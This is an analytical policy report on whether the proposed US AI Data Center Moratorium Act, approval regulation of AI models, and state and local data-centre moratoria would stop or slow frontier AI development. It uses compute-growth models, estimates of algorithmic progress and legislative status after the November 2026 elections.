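# Would banning data centres or creating an AI regulator stop frontier AI development?

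## The argument and the two policies it opposes

Critics of restrictions on frontier AI argue that neither a ban on new data centres nor a new government agency with power over AI models would stop development. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The critics claim that under a ban, construction would move elsewhere, existing sites would keep running, and better methods would make up for the missing hardware. They also claim that an agency's officials could not judge the technology, and that its powers would concentrate control in the state or in a few large firms.

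Both policies have reached the United States Congress. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal moratorium on building or expanding data centres. A bill from September 2026 would pause the training of large models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a column hostile to both measures, describes the bill.

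Few critics make the whole argument. Scholars at free-market institutes such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute attack the moratorium. The open-source advocate Jeremy Howard attacked the licensing of models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but rejects his moratorium in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She would rather Congress funded a safety institute with the power to carry out mandatory evaluations of frontier models, which would be somewhat like the kind of agency that Howard opposes. Besides its sponsors, the moratorium's supporters include the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and more than 500 organisations that have called for a national halt, by the count in Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center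 Moratorium*.

### Why frontier AI needs data centres

A frontier model is a neural network, a layered mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This takes less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Inference means running the finished model, for example when someone asks it to plan a trip. Recent "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, and need more computing in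 both training and use.

People in the field call all this computing power "compute". Chips that work on one training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually place them together in a large data centre with a large electricity supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, a government or seller can keep chips from a buyer, officials can measure compute, and a handful of companies dominate key steps of chip production. By contrast, anyone who has a trained model or an algorithm can copy it, because it is only information.

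Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A moratorium would interrupt rapid growth at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI data centers*, a running survey by the research organisation Epoch AI.

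Officials could enforce a construction ban without understanding AI models, because they would need to know only what a building contains and how much power it draws. Under approval regulation, by contrast, a firm may not release a product, or in stricter versions train a model, until an agency has licensed it. American precedents include the Food and Drug Administration's control of medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for applying the aviation procedure to AI. Under this plan, a firm proposing a training run above a large compute threshold must first obtain a training authorisation, for which it must supply a timeline, estimates of what the model will be able to do, and proof of security measures. During training, which is monitored, the regulator sets the requirements for release and the firm designs an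 experiment to meet each one. The firm may release the model only after the experiments have satisfied the regulator, and conditions continue to apply after release.

Unlike a construction ban, a licensing rule therefore applies to models trained in existing data centres. But it requires a public body with technical capacity, meaning the staff, access and tools to understand what it regulates.

### Claims against a construction ban

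The critics' main objection is displacement, meaning that a restricted activity moves to a place where the restriction does not apply. Purser contrasts data centres with nuclear weapons, which depend on rare materials that governments can control. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre and chips, and only the most advanced chips are comparably scarce. Supporters of a moratorium accept part of this. The AI Now Institute describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and treats such moves as a reason for a national ban. A national ban would address moves within the country but not moves abroad. Training may move abroad more easily than inference. A consultant whom Sunnucks quotes in *Data center diaspora* expects systems that answer American users to stay near them, while training sites go to countries such as Malaysia, India, Canada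 or Mexico.

It is less clear how much delay a move would cause. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that chip factories already run close to capacity, so hosting more compute in Europe would probably leave the world total unchanged. If so, chips kept out of the United States by a ban could be used elsewhere. But they would first need finished buildings and power connections, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that American projects progress faster than those in most other countries. *Resolved*, an essay for competitive debaters, concludes that a construction ban would slow development unless all the blocked sites were built elsewhere at once.

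The claim about existing sites is true. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, and a halt on building would not switch them off. Frontier developers could also take over capacity that others now use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. But developers could use up this reserve quickly. OpenAI was roughly quadrupling its compute each year. If it and Anthropic together held a fifth of the world's stock and kept quadrupling their compute after the stock stopped growing, they would need all of it in about fourteen months. Their compute would then be fixed. Epoch AI expects no "wall" at that point, since companies could keep researching and training new models with the compute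 they have.

What they could achieve with it depends on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of its pace vary widely. One set of estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) ranges from fourfold to eightfold gains in efficiency per year, with confidence intervals that run from no gain to tenfold. If the true figure is near the middle, a few years of progress on the same hardware would still bring large improvements.

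*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that methods can simply replace hardware. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. The researchers removed known improvements from a small model, singly and in combination, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together with gains reported in other papers, these improvements accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest of the gain seems to depend on scale. The team also compared transformers, the design behind current frontier models, with the older networks they replaced. The transformers were about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. By the team's reconstruction, two changes whose benefit depends on scale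 explain 88% of the gains (measured logarithmically) at 2023 levels of compute. The experiments used very small models, of at most 29 million weights, and the figures for large models are extrapolations. If they hold, many of the best methods work well because compute keeps growing. This weakens the critics' claim but does not refute it, because a construction ban would hold the scale of computing at its present high level rather than reduce it.

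### Claims against an agency

Some people who want more regulation support the charge that officials cannot judge the technology. Sanders said Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers know little about how developers build, test and protect their most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Howard adds that a firm with full access to a model will always know more about it than a government that sees it through a restricted service.

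*Certified Safe* argues instead that approval regulation remedies the gap in knowledge, because the firm has to produce the evidence before it can proceed. This is a fair reply to the complaint that officials lack information, but a weaker one to the complaint that they lack judgement. The plan's main unsolved problems, by its own account, include writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them. Without good tests, a regulator would receive a lot of documents and still have to guess whether a model was safe. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) makes a related objection about the siting of data centres. It borrows Adam Smith's "man of system", the planner who thinks he can arrange people like chess pieces, to mock officials who want to decide where large electricity loads go and on what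 terms. This objection is stronger against detailed conditions for each site than against a flat halt, which requires much less planning.

The claim about concentration of power combines two fears. The first is that officials would gain too much power. Howard warns that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". The second is that the existing leaders would be protected from competition, because a newcomer would need permission before it could match them and they would have a strong incentive to influence the board. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. *Certified Safe* cites the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation, which will strengthen the suspicion of capture for some readers,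 though a firm can also support a rule because it believes the danger is real. The Cato Institute also raises the fear of official power against the moratorium, which would give the federal government a say over individual plots of land.

Howard also argues that limits on training compute cannot be enforced, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that licensing would hand control to a few firms. Both can be true only if the law stops honest newcomers but not determined evaders. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged training on volunteers' pooled computers technically infeasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real progress since then in spreading work across sites, which helps developers with fewer resources, but it reports that frontier pre-training still uses tens or hundreds of thousands of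 chips.

### Stopping, slowing, moving and changing development

A policy that does not stop AI development can still delay new capabilities, move development to another place or firm, or change how developers work. "It would not stop AI" is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds. Developers might, for example, enlarge existing sites, spread training over several smaller ones, or keep an unlicensed model for use inside the company. These effects can occur together. A moratorium might send half the blocked projects abroad, delay the rest and push everyone towards more efficient methods.

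The sponsors of the 2026 moratorium bill present it only as a way to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Purser concedes that the bill may slow the growth of data centres somewhat, but objects that this would not be enough.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to think about the size of such a delay. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In their model the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves consume compute *E*:

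dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, with β and λ both positive.

The β term allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The researchers then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under these forecasts, AI models that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

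That scenario doesn't include a ban, so its dates don't forecast what a moratorium would do. But the equation does imply that if *E* is held constant, *A* keeps rising at an ever lower percentage rate, so even a complete freeze on compute would slow progress sharply without ending it. This assumes that compute, not research labour, is the bottleneck. If AI systems became good enough at research to improve algorithms rapidly on existing chips, progress would no longer depend on building data centres, and the critics' point about better methods would become much stronger.

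### "Ineffective" and "too costly"

Many opponents of a moratorium say both that it would achieve nothing and that it would be a disaster. The Washington Examiner op-ed *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future* says that a halt "would not slow global AI development" and also that it would weaken national security and slow scientific discovery. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*, proposed renaming the Sanders bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". When New York paused large projects in July 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) reported Senator John Fetterman's warning that "China wins".

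Critics can consistently call a ban in the United States alone both ineffective and costly, provided that "ineffective" refers to the world and "costly" to the United States. The chips would be used in other countries, global development would continue at about the same pace, and the United States would lose investment, influence over the technology and perhaps its military advantage.

The complaints conflict when they refer to the same developers. If American firms could continue at the same pace by using existing sites, better methods and new data centres in Malaysia, a ban would not give China the lead. If a ban did make them lose the lead, it must have slowed them down. Because they are ahead, it must also have delayed the world's most advanced AI work until a rival caught up.

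*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative estimate of that interval. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader, and the second source shrinks as the gap closes. A follower six months behind, which at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, and the frontier does not advance during that time. With as much compute as the leader, the follower needs only 4.4 months. The inputs come from a scenario, not measurements, and stopping all capability research is a far tighter restraint than stopping data centre construction. Even so, the model shows why a policy that let China overtake us would still have affected the pace of AI.

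A ban that bound every country with advanced chips would remove both displacement and the fear of a Chinese lead. Critics could still argue that existing sites and better methods would let development continue, or that the ban would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. Gan finds that two rival powers could both gain from a shared pause, but only while each can detect cheating in time to respond. The Sanders bill is not backed by an international agreement to pause. It tries to pressure other countries by banning exports of American AI hardware to those without comparable safeguards.

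## The AI Data Center Moratorium Act and how far it would slow AI

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States. It would also restrict exports of AI hardware, which the sponsors intend to keep construction from moving abroad. How much the bill would slow AI depends on how much computing power developers would lose and how much they could achieve without it.

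### What the bill would halt

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner develops or runs AI models there "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts and equipment typical of AI computing, meaning either at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack (the cabinet that holds the computers) or cooling that brings liquid to individual components.

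These thresholds are low for frontier AI. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks average about 159 megawatts each, so a developer could not escape the halt by building slightly smaller ones. Splitting one campus into several legal units would not work either, because connected or adjacent sites under common control count as one. A developer might instead train a model across small sites scattered around the country, but the "at scale" test has no minimum size, and officials could apply it to the whole network.

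Purser complains in Asterisk that the definition is too broad. Companies also use powerful racks for ordinary cloud services, and AI accounted for only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025. The halt could therefore cover facilities for video streaming, shopping and online banking. This is a drawback, but the broad definition makes the rule easier to enforce. An inspector can measure power and cooling, while a rule that applied only to AI work would require the inspector to find out what the computers were doing.

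Under the bill, "construction or upgrading" may not "commence or proceed". Builders would have to stop work on unfinished sites, since there is no exemption for projects already under way. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with a newer generation would probably count, while replacing a broken chip with an identical one might not. The meaning of upgrading matters a lot for the claim that existing sites would keep AI development going. Compute would keep growing without new construction if owners could refit their buildings with each new generation of chips, but would otherwise stay close to its level when the bill became law.

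The Secretary of Energy would enforce the halt through subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on compliance. The bill does not specify a fine for a company that builds anyway. It also requires the Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy use, water use, emissions and finances.

### How the halt would end

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met a list of conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to review and approve AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that the economic gains from AI reach workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Any data centre built afterwards would need the consent of the affected communities and would have to create union jobs. It could not receive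 subsidies, raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment.

The bill combines the two policies that critics attack, a moratorium on data centres and approval regulation, because building could not resume until the government had the power to license AI products. Companies would need approval only to release a model, so they could still train one and use it internally.

Purser calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems together makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion piece against the bill, Lacalle (2026) describes the result as an open-ended ban, since Congress struggles even to pass a budget. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. But repeal would also need the president's signature or enough votes to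 override a veto, so a deadlock in Washington would keep the moratorium in place.

### The export clause

The Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit, from the day of enactment, exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres or in large-scale training. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. It would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within one.

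Probably no country would qualify at first. A government would need rules comparable to the bill's on product approval, sharing wealth, community consent, subsidies and union labour, and the United States itself would not yet have them. Read literally, the clause would block exports of American AI hardware to almost every country. Purser objects that this would force American labour and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. She would rather use the American lead in chips to promote international cooperation on AI safety. She also warns that long-lasting controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. The record of chip controls since 2022 gives some evidence on whether this happens.

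The clause greatly weakens the simplest version of the displacement argument. A company could lawfully build a data centre in Malaysia, but it could not lawfully export American hardware to fill it. Much would depend on enforcement, and on whether the Commerce Department could control chips made in Asia that never enter the United States. If it could not, manufacturers could ship those chips straight to foreign sites.

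### Status after the November 2026 elections

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. Sanders introduced the Senate version on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). At the end of August, LegiScan's bill tracker showed no action in either chamber after the bill was referred to committees (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

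The bill had little support for most of the year. In March, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) judged it unlikely to advance and noted that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea. On 1 July, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data centre legislation, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration. By the end of July, the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, was threatening a national moratorium if Congress did not adopt guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026).

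Democrats then won both chambers in November, by 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Data centres were a prominent issue. A Newsweek analysis found that the lawmakers keenest to speed up construction were the most likely to lose their seats, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called on Congress to pass the bill (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026).

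The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They will compete with Democrats who want to regulate data centres rather than stop them. Representative Greg Landsman, who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, is planning a large bill on electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). The party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has made electricity costs a priority. A week after the elections, he voted to advance a permitting bill that environmental groups expect to speed up data centre construction (Common Dreams, *Schumer Faces Fresh Call to Step Aside Over Latest Vote With GOP*).

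President Trump is the larger obstacle. He has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal restrictions on AI, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic party would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. The moratorium is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him.

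### From buildings to compute

Purser's main objection is that the bill acts on AI only indirectly. In Asterisk, she calls it a "double-bank shot". Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute, and so limit what AI models can do, but either step could fail.

Purser argues that restricting data centres in one place may not limit compute, because construction continues elsewhere. She cites Singapore's pause from 2019 to 2022, during which the wider region kept building, and the ambitions of the Gulf states. She quotes forecasts that data centre capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI.

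These figures show that other governments want the industry, but they are small compared with what the United States would give up. The expected growth in the Middle East is 2.3 gigawatts for data centres of every kind, about a seventh of the 15.7 gigawatts of AI computing equipment that Epoch AI already tracks. The Saudi money is less than 6% of the $690 billion to $725 billion Lacalle gives for total AI capital spending in 2026. A small country's pause can push construction to its neighbours because they have room for it, but other countries would find it much harder to make room for most of the world's AI construction.

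Other countries could expand their plans in response, but this would take time. By Lacalle's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre takes around 24 months to build in the United States and 42 months in Germany. China can finish one in less than twelve months, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, which Lacalle calls China's binding constraint. Chips that would have gone to American data centres without a moratorium therefore could not legally go to China, even though it can build fastest.

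Lacalle also puts the American share of newly acquired AI compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. If the moratorium ended all American additions and other countries kept adding compute at their old pace, the world would at first add roughly 22% as much as before. The figure would be higher if the blocked chips went to other countries, and lower if the export clause also stopped construction there.

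The moratorium would affect the leading developers later than everyone else, because they could keep growing for about fourteen months by taking over existing capacity. It would be harder on companies with no compute of their own. The Cato Institute warns that a shortage of infrastructure would make it more difficult to start "the next great company in a garage". Of the claims that the moratorium would concentrate the industry, this one best matches the bill. A fixed supply of chips would favour firms that already held them or could pay the most for them, so a few large firms would probably gain market share.

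### Slowing AI as the sponsors' aim

The sponsors want only to slow AI while Congress writes rules, so Purser's objection that the bill would not stop development doesn't refute their main argument. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office does make one larger claim in its release, that the export ban will "stop a global race" to build dangerous AI. The ban could achieve far less than that against a country that makes its own chips.

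Purser also doubts that AI safety drives the bill. She notes that Sanders's statement opens with the environment and electricity prices and covers the risks of AI last. But nearly all the findings in the U.S. Senate bill are warnings about AI or calls to regulate or pause it, and only one, about a Meta site in Louisiana, concerns a data centre's electricity use. Two of the people quoted in support, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, favoured slowing down on condition that other countries did the same, whereas the American halt would begin regardless of what other countries did.

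Her better question is what Congress would do with the time. The bill neither funds safety research nor sets up a body to do it. It lists laws that Congress should pass and relies on the halt to create pressure to pass them. That could work, because AI companies would have a strong reason to accept regulation if it were the only way to resume building. But the pressure could also go towards settling issues other than safety, since a dispute over union labour would prolong the moratorium as surely as one over testing dangerous models. The value of the delay therefore depends on how Congress handles these disputes, as well as on how long the delay lasts.

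### From compute to capability

The November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues is the best available tool for estimating the length of the delay. In that model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Algorithms improve through experiments that use compute *E*. The proportional rule follows in three steps.

1. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β, so the growth of experimental compute pushes it up while past progress pulls it down. After a while the two effects balance, and *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

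2. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate *g*. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

 γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*,

 where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

3. The steady growth of both the time horizon and compute from 2019 to 2025 implies that γ was constant. If it remains so, the growth of the horizon stays proportional to *g*.

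A compute limit would slow AI development more than it first appears to, because developers use compute both for larger training runs and for the experiments that make each run more efficient.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same training methods, so *A* is roughly fixed. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

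The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Correcting for this raised the fit to 95%. The estimated γ was 0.454, which means that doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon metric, normally would. They don't consider the evidence decisive. A more important limitation is that the test covers only the link between training compute and the time horizon. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether progress in algorithms depends on compute.

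To forecast delays under OpenAI's spending plans, the researchers estimated the company's past research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI data. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper for a given amount of computing. The delay for one-month tasks is longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because AI models reach 80% later, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins.

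The results also depend on whether the returns to compute diminish. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line, the fit improved slightly, and the estimated delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They therefore regard their main figures as a lower bound on the delay if returns are diminishing and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

### A worked example

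Suppose the best AI model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, or two working days. To reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. Under the proportional rule, each doubling takes twice as long if compute grows half as fast, and four times as long if it grows a quarter as fast.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months. The table gives the waiting time under each assumption. These numbers are calculated from the model's rule and are not forecasts.

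| Doubling time before the slowdown | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved | Compute growth cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 47 months | 95 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months | 54 months |

The last column most closely matches a moratorium that ended American additions and left other countries' plans unchanged. It implies a delay of almost six years at the slower pace and more than three years at the faster one. If half the growth continued, Congress would still gain one to two years. Delays of this size would be useful, but they are long enough for a rival with its own chips to catch up.

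The four-month figure also raises a problem for the model, which is based on steady growth in both the time horizon and compute. If the horizon now grows almost twice as fast but compute does not, something other than compute explains the difference, and the rule linking them has changed. Better training methods could be responsible. In that case, a limit on compute might slow progress less than the second row suggests.

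A complete freeze is harder to show in a table because *A* would no longer grow at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues set λ/β to 0.95, which implies that about half the growth of the horizon comes directly from larger training runs. A freeze would remove that half at once, and the rest would fade as ideas became harder to find. If compute had been doubling every seven months before the freeze, the equations imply that the horizon would grow from 16 hours to between 37 hours (for λ = 1) and 53 hours (for λ = 0.5) after five years of frozen compute. Without the freeze, it would pass 37 hours in about nine months.

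Developers could soften this effect by moving chips from serving customers to research, since the model includes only research compute. They could also move chips from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses a tenth of research compute. On that assumption, a developer that gave up experiments entirely could make its training runs ten times as large, which would raise the time horizon by a factor of about 2.8 with γ at 0.454. But it could do this only once, and it would stop looking for better algorithms.

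### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate the pace of algorithmic progress, though indirectly. They work out how much effective compute must have grown to produce the growth in the time horizon, subtract the actual growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. This gives an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times per year, close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues based on language models' prediction errors.

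This method has the advantage of including post-training improvements, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. But the uncertainty is very large, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to about 37 times per year. The central figure is a little below the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

A high number would not settle the argument in the critics' favour, because developers made the past gains while their compute was growing quickly, and the gains may have depended on that growth. Researchers may have needed more chips to find and test new ideas, as the model assumes. Some of the ideas may also work well only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. The critics need evidence that algorithms would keep improving at a similar rate with compute held constant, and the historical estimates cannot provide it because compute was growing throughout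 the period they cover.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

The main doubt about the model is whether compute, rather than labour, is the bottleneck. Researchers with fewer chips might choose their experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, or rely more on theory. AI systems that could do research would make research labour abundant. In the extreme case, which researchers call a "software-only singularity", AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, which then make further improvements even faster, all on existing chips. In a 2025 essay, Tom Davidson examined whether a shortage of compute would prevent this. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes this scenario and that its forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

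An appendix adds human labour to the equation. Research then depends on both compute and labour, and a 1% increase in either has a fixed percentage effect. The appendix uses an estimate from a 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill that labour has about two-thirds of the weight at OpenAI. The company's staff has been growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. With these numbers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

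The change is small for two reasons. Labour affects only the search for algorithms, while training runs still need chips. OpenAI's staff also grows more slowly than its compute, so labour was already contributing less to progress. But the calculation assumes ordinary hiring, and the same equation gives quite different answers if AI systems do the research.

With compute frozen and staff growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, the horizon would eventually double only about every five years. If effective research labour, including AI systems, instead grew tenfold each year, the horizon would double about every year. Cancelling the effect of the freeze and keeping the old seven-month doubling time would require labour to grow about sixtyfold each year. These figures are calculated from the appendix's central estimates.

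With the appendix's values, growth in AI labour on existing chips would slow down over time. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency lets 1% more AI researchers run on the same hardware. That extra labour eventually supports only about 0.64% more efficiency (0.67 × 0.95), so each round of the loop is smaller than the last. The loop would sustain itself if that figure reached 1%. This would happen if ideas became harder to find more slowly than the estimates suggest, or if better algorithms also made each AI researcher much more capable instead of only reducing the compute each one needs.

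The equation's fixed weights may be wrong. They imply that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If researchers need a minimum number of large experiments to learn which methods work at the frontier, extra labour would soon stop helping without more chips. If AI systems could predict the results of those experiments, labour would replace compute more easily than the equation implies. Evidence from normal times can't easily separate these cases, because AI companies have expanded their staff and compute together. Experiments are still needed, as Ho and Whitfill argue in their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

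A moratorium would also make AI labour scarcer, since the AI systems that do research run on the same chips as everything else. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to divide it between customers, training, experiments and these systems. The bill would therefore slow AI development somewhat even if AI could automate most research. This effect would shrink as AI systems became able to do more research per chip, so a moratorium would probably slow AI more if it began before they could do most of the research.

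## State and local data centre moratoria in the United States

While the federal bill is pending in Congress, states, counties and towns have imposed their own moratoria. Few of the officials who imposed them had frontier AI in mind, but the results show how developers react when one place stops accepting data centres.

### What the measures cover

New York became the first state with a moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. The order pauses state environmental permits for up to one year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). During the pause, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation has to identify possible new rules for data centres. The threshold exempts small facilities but would cover a typical frontier site.

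Texas has had two pauses. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving large new connections. In September, the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres. The environmental regulator resumed reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election, but the grid pause continues, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). ERCOT must report on the audit by 10 December, and the state utility regulator meets a week later.

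Towns and counties have acted in much larger numbers. Brookings counted at least 100 local moratoria in July. By September, the research firm SemiAnalysis had found more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). The Financial Times reports that more than 1,000 municipalities have some kind of restriction, according to Gerke's *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* (2026). The typical local moratorium temporarily freezes new applications but doesn't revoke existing approvals, so in practice it exempts most projects under way.

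Maine would have acted before New York, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the legislature's bill to bar data centre permits until November 2027. In a letter quoted in Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, she called a pause "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with strong local support in the town of Jay.

According to Brookings, the public worries mostly about the environment, costs and large facilities near people's homes, though some residents also fear AI's effect on jobs. Continued AI progress therefore doesn't mean that the moratoria have failed to achieve their purpose. It is also weak evidence about a national ban, because a developer that one county turns away can apply to the next, which makes relocation easier and delays shorter than they would be if the whole country stopped building. Local moratoria are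 better evidence of how much planned construction a freeze can affect and how developers get round it.

### Cancelled and delayed projects

SemiAnalysis used analysts and AI research agents to check each active restriction against the records of thousands of projects. It counted a project as delayed only if a moratorium covered the plot, was in force when the developer needed approval, and the developer had no way around it. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Those three projects equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to come online in 2027. New York's order accounted for 0.8 gigawatts of the delayed capacity, and local measures accounted for the other 1.5.

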